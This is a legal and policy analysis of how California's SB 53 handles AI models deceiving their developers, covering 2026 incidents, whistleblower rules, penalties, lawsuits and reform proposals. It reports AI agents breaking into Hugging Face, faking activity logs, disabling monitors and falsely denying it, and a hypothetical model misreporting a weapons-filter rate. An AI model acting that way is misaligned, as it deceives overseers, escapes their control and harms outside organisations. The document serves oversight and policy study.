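A developer that catches its model lying usually holds all the evidence, including the logs, the prompts and the model's written reasoning, and employs the people who can interpret it. The developer also decides whether its own finding is a critical safety incident under SB 53. If it wrongly decides that the finding doesn't qualify, or knows that it does and stays silent, Cal OES receives no report and has no particular reason to inquire.

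The other three kinds of incident are harder to hide because they involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which someone outside the company usually knows about. Deception that staff catch during testing may leave only a few lines in a log. SB 53 does not require developers to keep such logs or to record why they decided against a report. It also gives no state official the right to inspect a developer's systems, so the state mostly has to wait for someone to notice an incident or disclose it.

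### Victims and outside evaluators

When an agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim may find traces of the attack and can report it to Cal OES, as anyone can. But the deception provision concerns lies told to the developer, and a victim can't see whether the agents also falsified records inside the developer's test environment. Victims may not discover the attack themselves. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected.

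Outside evaluators can see much more. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Outsiders can therefore find what a developer has missed or left unpublished. The late disclosures don't prove that the companies hid anything, since they may not have known about the breakouts either.

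Evaluators can see internal records only if the developer grants them access. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but not to give any particular evaluator access. It also doesn't require evaluators to tell the state about a model's lie that the developer failed to report, and its ban on contracts that prevent disclosure protects only certain employees.

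### What protects an employee who speaks up

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", whom the California Legislature defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone whose job is to test a weapons filter clearly qualifies. An engineer who notices that a coding agent switched off its log may be the only person who knows, but probably doesn't qualify unless overseeing agents is part of the job.

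Covered employees may take their information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has violated SB 53. The second is easier to meet for an unreported lie because the employee doesn't have to show how large the danger is. An employee who reasonably but wrongly thinks the lie was reportable is still protected, which is important because the test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague.

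That list omits journalists, outside safety organisations and Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the incident reports. A covered employee who wants the full protection of these rules should therefore go to the attorney general before filing anything through the public portal. The act lets covered employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or adopt any policy or contract that prevents one. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. It can also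 order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue that order, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. If an employee uses the channel on the day the company discovers a lie, the 15-day deadline for telling Cal OES can pass before the first monthly update. The channel may be more useful as a record that directors were told.

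Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. But SB 53 expressly preserves California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, including for employees who are not "covered" and want to report violations of the act. The engineer who noticed the gap in the log could therefore tell the attorney general that the company had broken its duty to report and still have legal protection.

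This reply is only partly convincing, because the general law mainly protects people who report violations of law. Suppose the agent's lie was alarming but fell just short of the risk test. The developer would have no duty to report it, so there would be no violation of that duty for the engineer to disclose. A covered employee could still be protected for reporting the danger itself, if it was specific and substantial. The narrow definition of "covered employee" therefore does the most harm in cases that the reporting duty also excludes.

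### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced the researchers' posts. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for the firing was how Korbak communicated with METR, and that it provided no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being given a similar reason, talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any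 of the company's intellectual property. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety leadership said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI said that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Zvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. It did not say publicly what else they had done. Zvi adds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record, but that record is not evidence of what happened here. The public facts don't show which account is right.

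SB 53 would probably not protect the three researchers if OpenAI fired them purely for what they told METR. All three worked on safety teams and were probably covered employees, but METR is a private nonprofit, so giving it information is not a protected disclosure under the act, however true or important the information is.

Korbak's internal warnings to a manager can be protected if Korbak had reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring posed a specific and substantial danger. If Korbak could show that the warnings contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired Korbak anyway for breaking its policies. That might be difficult to prove if the company really put nothing in writing.

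Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. Still, evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what to ask for. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, both groups are less likely to bring an unreported incident to light.

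### What a watchdog can see

Watchdog groups cannot see a developer's logs, but they can compare what it promised with what it published. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. In its published framework from May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

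OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it described the May document as an explanation of how its practices match regulatory requirements. This defence is weakest on loss of control, which the older policy does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would have kept its promise to assess the models, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducts under its framework, including the results.

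The allegation concerns missing risk assessments, not a failure by OpenAI to report an incident. A watchdog would struggle to build a similar case about a model's unreported lie, because SB 53 makes frameworks and system cards public but keeps incident reports confidential. The public therefore can't distinguish a developer that hides an incident from one that has never had any.

### Fines for large developers only

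A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to impose the penalty. The same maximum applies if the developer makes a banned misleading statement, fails to publish or submit a required document, or doesn't follow its own framework.

Hiding one incident can therefore involve several violations. Suppose a large developer discovers that its model lied about the weapons filter, which blocks 90% of dangerous requests rather than 99%. The developer never tells Cal OES, keeps advertising the 99% figure, and ignores a promise in its framework to escalate such findings. If the incident was reportable, the developer could owe up to $3 million. The statute has no provision on whether each additional day without a report counts as a new violation.

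These fines are small for the companies involved. A developer counts as large only if its revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is always below 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. If a company put its chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected fine for one unreported incident would be at most $100,000. Delaying a major release to repair a safeguard could easily cost more. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, and a company has more reason to fear what investigators might find and how customers would react.

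The attorney general would have to prove every element of the deception provision, including the increase in catastrophic risk, largely from the company's own records. But SB 53 has no good-faith defence for failing to report, so a developer that honestly misjudged whether the increase was "material" would still be in violation. A court could treat the mistake as less severe and set a low fine. A developer that stays silent may also escape a penalty if the state sues too late. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53 doesn't extend that period or say whether it starts when the developer misses the deadline or when the state finds out.

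Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that concealed the filter lie would break the law without risking this fine. Its covered employees would still be protected from retaliation, though the company would not have to give them an anonymous reporting channel. The attorney general might try to sue such a company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which supports that approach. The start-up could reply that the Legislature chose to fine only large developers and that the state was trying to get around that choice.

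### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A large developer that hides an incident could break these rules, because its required risk summaries and transparency reports would be hard to write truthfully while leaving out a model's deception that corrupted an important safety test.

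The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that published the 99% figure after checking a sample of the results itself would probably qualify. If it had let the model grade its own safeguard and checked nothing, it might have believed the figure sincerely, but the belief would have been unreasonable and the exception would not apply. Once staff know that the filter blocks only 90%, repeating the old figure is neither honest nor reasonable.

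Leaving the old figure on a website is a harder case. The exception protected the statement when the developer made it, and SB 53 contains no express duty to correct it. But the developer now knows that the page is still misleading readers, so relying on the exception would be unwise.

### The states investigate

Prosecutors can demand records whether or not a company thinks an incident was reportable. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

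Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena of OpenAI at the start of October. Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Myrow (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Such demands partly make up for SB 53's lack of a rule on keeping logs.

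### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. According to news reports, the suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also reportedly claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

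The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Broadband Breakfast. The wording is close to SB 53's deception provision, but Bonta uses it to argue that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that OpenAI allegedly told the public its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out. A statement like that might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, if it concerned catastrophic risk.

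Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control that hurts nobody is not reportable by itself, so the figure is not a count of missing reports. Some of the incidents may have involved reportable deception, but the total doesn't show how many.

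The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office said OpenAI had left "detailed questions" unanswered, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

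OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reported that the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A company can give many briefings and still hand over few internal records, so the two accounts of the investigation could both be largely true.

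Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI failed to report anything to Cal OES. Bonta could win even if OpenAI filed every report that SB 53 required, and a win for OpenAI would not show that it had filed them. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim, since the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws make unlawful, but the suit is not evidence of a breach.

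The choice of laws doesn't suggest that Bonta considers OpenAI's reporting adequate, either. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court order changes to a company's practices, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The $2,500 penalty could also apply many times. In a 1973 false advertising case, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who had received a misleading sales pitch. By that method, a misleading promise made to 400 people would carry the same maximum penalty as one violation of SB 53. It would also have been awkward to claim that OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face attack after a Cal OES official had said publicly that the attack didn't meet the threshold.

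No court had ruled on either claim by November 17. The following Sunday, Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

The suit could still uncover an unreported incident. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Cal OES can share its incident reports with other state agencies, so Bonta's office could compare OpenAI's filings with its list of more than 80 cases. Nobody outside government can make that comparison. If one of those cases was a deception that OpenAI should have reported but didn't, Bonta could seek the SB 53 penalty as well. But if the parties settle before trial, the public may never see the evidence.

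## Whether more incidents should be reportable

The companies probably had no duty to report most of the known incidents of 2026 to Cal OES, so stricter enforcement would not have led to those reports. None of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed clearly met every part of the deception provision. On September 18, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control such as the attack on Hugging Face, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

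California could keep the present reporting duty, with or without adding a confidential channel for near misses. It could drop the words about catastrophic risk, so that developers must report any unprovoked deception against their controls. Or it could replace the judgement about risk with a list of observable events, such as an agent switching off a monitor.

### The case for a short list

A narrow duty produces few reports, so officials can take each one seriously. Cal OES spends much of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and SB 53 requires it to review every incident report a developer files. If developers had to report every unauthorised action by an agent, the number of reports could grow quickly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.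 At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 such tests would have about 400 incidents to report. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary products, but developers also run tests under such conditions.

Broad reporting duties backed by fines can encourage over-reporting, as banking shows. American financial firms must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. They risk a penalty if they miss one but lose little by reporting an innocent customer, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Frontier developers under such a duty would have a similar reason to file whenever they were in doubt.

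A wider duty could also discourage careful testing. A company that watches its agents closely finds more misbehaviour, and Cal OES can pass the company's reports to the attorney general. The current exclusion for elicitation tests solves only part of this problem, since most of the known incidents of 2026 came from ordinary work or from tests of hacking skill.

The argument about volume is weaker than the banking figure suggests, because there are thousands of banks and only a few frontier developers. Four laboratories disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive counted roughly 30 of these accounts and put the likely total at more than 80. One official could read 80 short reports in a week. A legal duty would reveal more cases, but Cal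 OES could sort them by urgency.

In their Carnegie Endowment study, Ziosi and colleagues treat this sorting, or triage, as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. In the summary, they call for the government to receive "sufficient information on serious incidents", which would not require a report of every malfunction. They also describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. The law would generate very little evidence if its reporting duty were so narrow that it produced no reports.

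### The case for a longer one

The main objection to the present test is that developers apply it to themselves. Cal OES' portal page calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but whether a lie "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe is not an objective question. A company planning a release the following week has a reason to decide that it doesn't need to file. If it doesn't file, officials won't know about the decision and so can't challenge it.

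Warnings are also most useful before anyone is hurt. In September 1977, for example, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to warn other plants, but it didn't. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

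The 1977 event at Davis-Besse supports early reporting, but also the worry that agencies lack the capacity to act on reports. The federal regulator knew about the event and didn't get the lesson to Three Mile Island's operators either. Reporting helps only if someone reads the report, understands it and tells the people who could make the same mistake.

A single report may also look trivial until officials compare it with others. An agent that silences its safety alerts may have misunderstood an instruction, but if agents at three companies do so in the same month, the cause is probably something the companies' training methods have in common. Each company would see only its own case and could reasonably conclude that the risk had not materially increased.

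### Reporting all unprovoked deception

Dropping the risk element would return the provision to roughly what it was in July 2025. OpenAI would then probably have had to report Astra's false denial that it had removed a monitor, and perhaps the attempts to falsify records during the Hugging Face test. Anthropic's four break-ins would still be outside the duty, because Anthropic found no deception of its staff or monitors. The change would therefore still miss several incidents that alarmed the public, while adding some that drew little attention.

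Dropping the risk requirement would also shift the argument from how much risk the deception added to what the model was trying to do. Suppose a coding agent tells an automated reviewer that it has run a spelling check when it hasn't. If "to subvert the controls or monitoring" is read broadly, developers would have to report even incidents this trivial. If the phrase requires the model to have planned its escape from oversight, almost no incidents would be reportable.

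Lawmakers could avoid both results by limiting the duty to deception about a safeguard that the developer relies on to manage catastrophic risk. For example, a developer would have to report deception about a weapons filter but not about a spelling check. The developer would still have to decide whether the model had deceived it, but would no longer have to estimate how much more likely a disaster had become.

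### Observable triggers

A list of triggers would avoid most questions about motive. Developers might have to report whenever a frontier model, without authorisation, did any of the following:

- switched off, blocked or altered monitoring;
- reached a computer, account or network outside its assigned environment;
- changed or deleted its activity logs;
- copied its own weights.

Engineers could usually check these within hours. The list would cover the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four incidents and both of OpenAI's October cases, including the one in which the agent may have honestly misread an instruction. It might also survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than the present form, because developers would report facts rather than predict risk.

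However, triggers depend on the limits a company sets. A developer that gives its agents access to everything will record fewer breaches than one that confines them tightly, so it could look safer despite being less careful. A fixed list would also go out of date as models found new ways around their controls. A model can also leave every monitor running, stay inside its environment and still lie about a safety test, which is the kind of case Senator Wiener's office used to explain the deception provision.

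### The federal definition of a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set an agent's task or keep it under human oversight. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

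This is close to a list of observable triggers, but more flexible. The operator's policies can be "explicit or implicit", so a company can't avoid the definition by not writing its rules down.

Unlike California's deception provision, the federal definition of a control incident requires neither deception nor catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. The attack is outside the deception provision, but it would very probably be a control incident under the federal definition.

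The federal definition is narrower in one respect, because an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys by lying to its developer's monitors, the agencies treat the lie as instructed. California's text contains no such exception. The word "uninstructed" could also cause disputes like those over "to subvert". OpenAI said its agents had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and in a dispute over such a case, the parties would have to decide what the instructions allowed. They could also disagree about what counts as "significant".

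NIST calls the publication a "voluntary document", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under its practices, companies meet their existing legal duties and then, if they are willing, share information about control incidents with NIST and the NSA. Cal OES could therefore hardly accept the publication in place of SB 53's reporting rules. The practices could still influence the courts. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, so a developer that ignores them may have to explain why in a lawsuit.

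### Confidential reports of near misses

The same guidance defines a near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A typical example would be an agent that tries to switch off its log and fails because it lacks permission. Kolt and colleagues observed in 2024 that existing AI incident databases did not track near misses. One held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use.

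People will file many such reports when it is safe to do so. NASA's confidential aviation system has received an average of about 40,000 a year since 1976. Its managers can handle that many because most need no investigation and the reports are useful for the patterns they reveal. A similar system for AI should collect the same few facts about each event. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the effects.

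Simply adding near misses to SB 53's list of reportable incidents would probably fail, because Cal OES can send reports to the attorney general, who can sue. California would need a neutral recipient like NASA, or a rule that bars prosecutors from using a near-miss report against the company that filed it.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal notices to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses fit better in the ongoing exchange. An AI agent's failed attempt to switch off a log rarely calls for an official response, but another developer might want to check whether its own agents have tried the same thing.

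All these options would still apply only to frontier developers. Under SB 53, the maker of a model below the computing threshold would not have to report anything, even if the model deceived it constantly. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent incident reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents built with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

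### OpenAI's request

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

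That definition fits the Hugging Face attack but hardly covers internal deception. If a model lies to its developer about a weapons filter, no third party's security is involved. The definition would also exclude Astra's removal of a monitor and its later denial, unless the unmonitored software could have broken into another organisation. Even some outside attacks might not qualify, because the definition joins its two conditions with "and". An agent that broke into a company and crashed its servers without touching confidential information would meet only the first.

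OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections to "prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls". This request is closer to the deception provision because it concerns the developer's own systems. But it is about prevention, so a developer whose protections failed would not necessarily have to tell anyone. It is also limited to security controls, which may not include a filter on what a chatbot tells its users.

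Fortune (2026) described the request as going beyond reporting, which is fair with regard to monitoring. Compulsory monitoring could also make the present duty more effective indirectly, because developers would catch more deception and have to decide whether to report it. But as these accounts describe it, the request would not make any additional deception reportable.

### What California changed in 2026

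No amendment to SB 53's incident list appears to have become law in 2026. The Legislature's session ended on August 31, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments*, so lawmakers had little time to act on OpenAI's request. Newsom asked for a wider definition on September 18, after the session had ended. There is no public sign of a bill to change the list, though one could have died in committee unnoticed.

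Lawmakers did pass related measures, including SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and became law on September 9 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). OpenAI backed four California bills that month, but none was about incident reporting. They covered independent assessments, auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and biological threats (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

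The state's recommendations followed in November. They would "expand safety incident reporting", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The present test would be hard to apply in that time. A developer can establish within two days that an agent disabled a monitor, but it may need much longer to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. If lawmakers want reports within 48 hours, they will probably have to base the test more on observable events.

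Starting December 7, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. In late November, Governor Newsom was considering a special session, but he needed legislative leaders to agree and had less than six weeks left in his term, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

### One false report under each rule

In the earlier example, the weaker model reported that a weapons filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests when it actually blocked 90%. Suppose the model lied to get past the check, and nobody had designed the test to provoke deception. Suppose also that staff discover the lie from the logs before release, and new tests confirm that the model knows little about weapons that a search engine couldn't supply.

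| Rule | Would the developer have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present test | Probably not | The model is too weak for the failing filter to create a material risk |
| No risk element | Yes | The model deceived its developer to subvert a control |
| Deception about a safeguard against catastrophe | Yes, if the developer relies on the filter for that purpose | The model's weakness makes no difference |
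| Observable triggers listed above | No | The model left the monitoring and logs alone and stayed inside its environment |
| Federal practices | No, but it could share the case voluntarily | The false report is arguably a control incident or a near miss |
| Confidential near-miss channel | Only if lawmakers made the channel compulsory | The developer caught the lie before release |
| OpenAI's request | No | No third party is involved |

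Lawmakers could fix the gap in the fourth row by also requiring developers to report whenever a model's account of a safety test differs from the logs in a way that makes a safeguard look better than it was. This requirement would not depend on motive or catastrophic risk. It would also cover honest mistakes, so lawmakers would need to set a minimum size for the discrepancy. Any sensible minimum should include a discrepancy of nine percentage points on a weapons filter, but probably exclude one of a tenth of a point.
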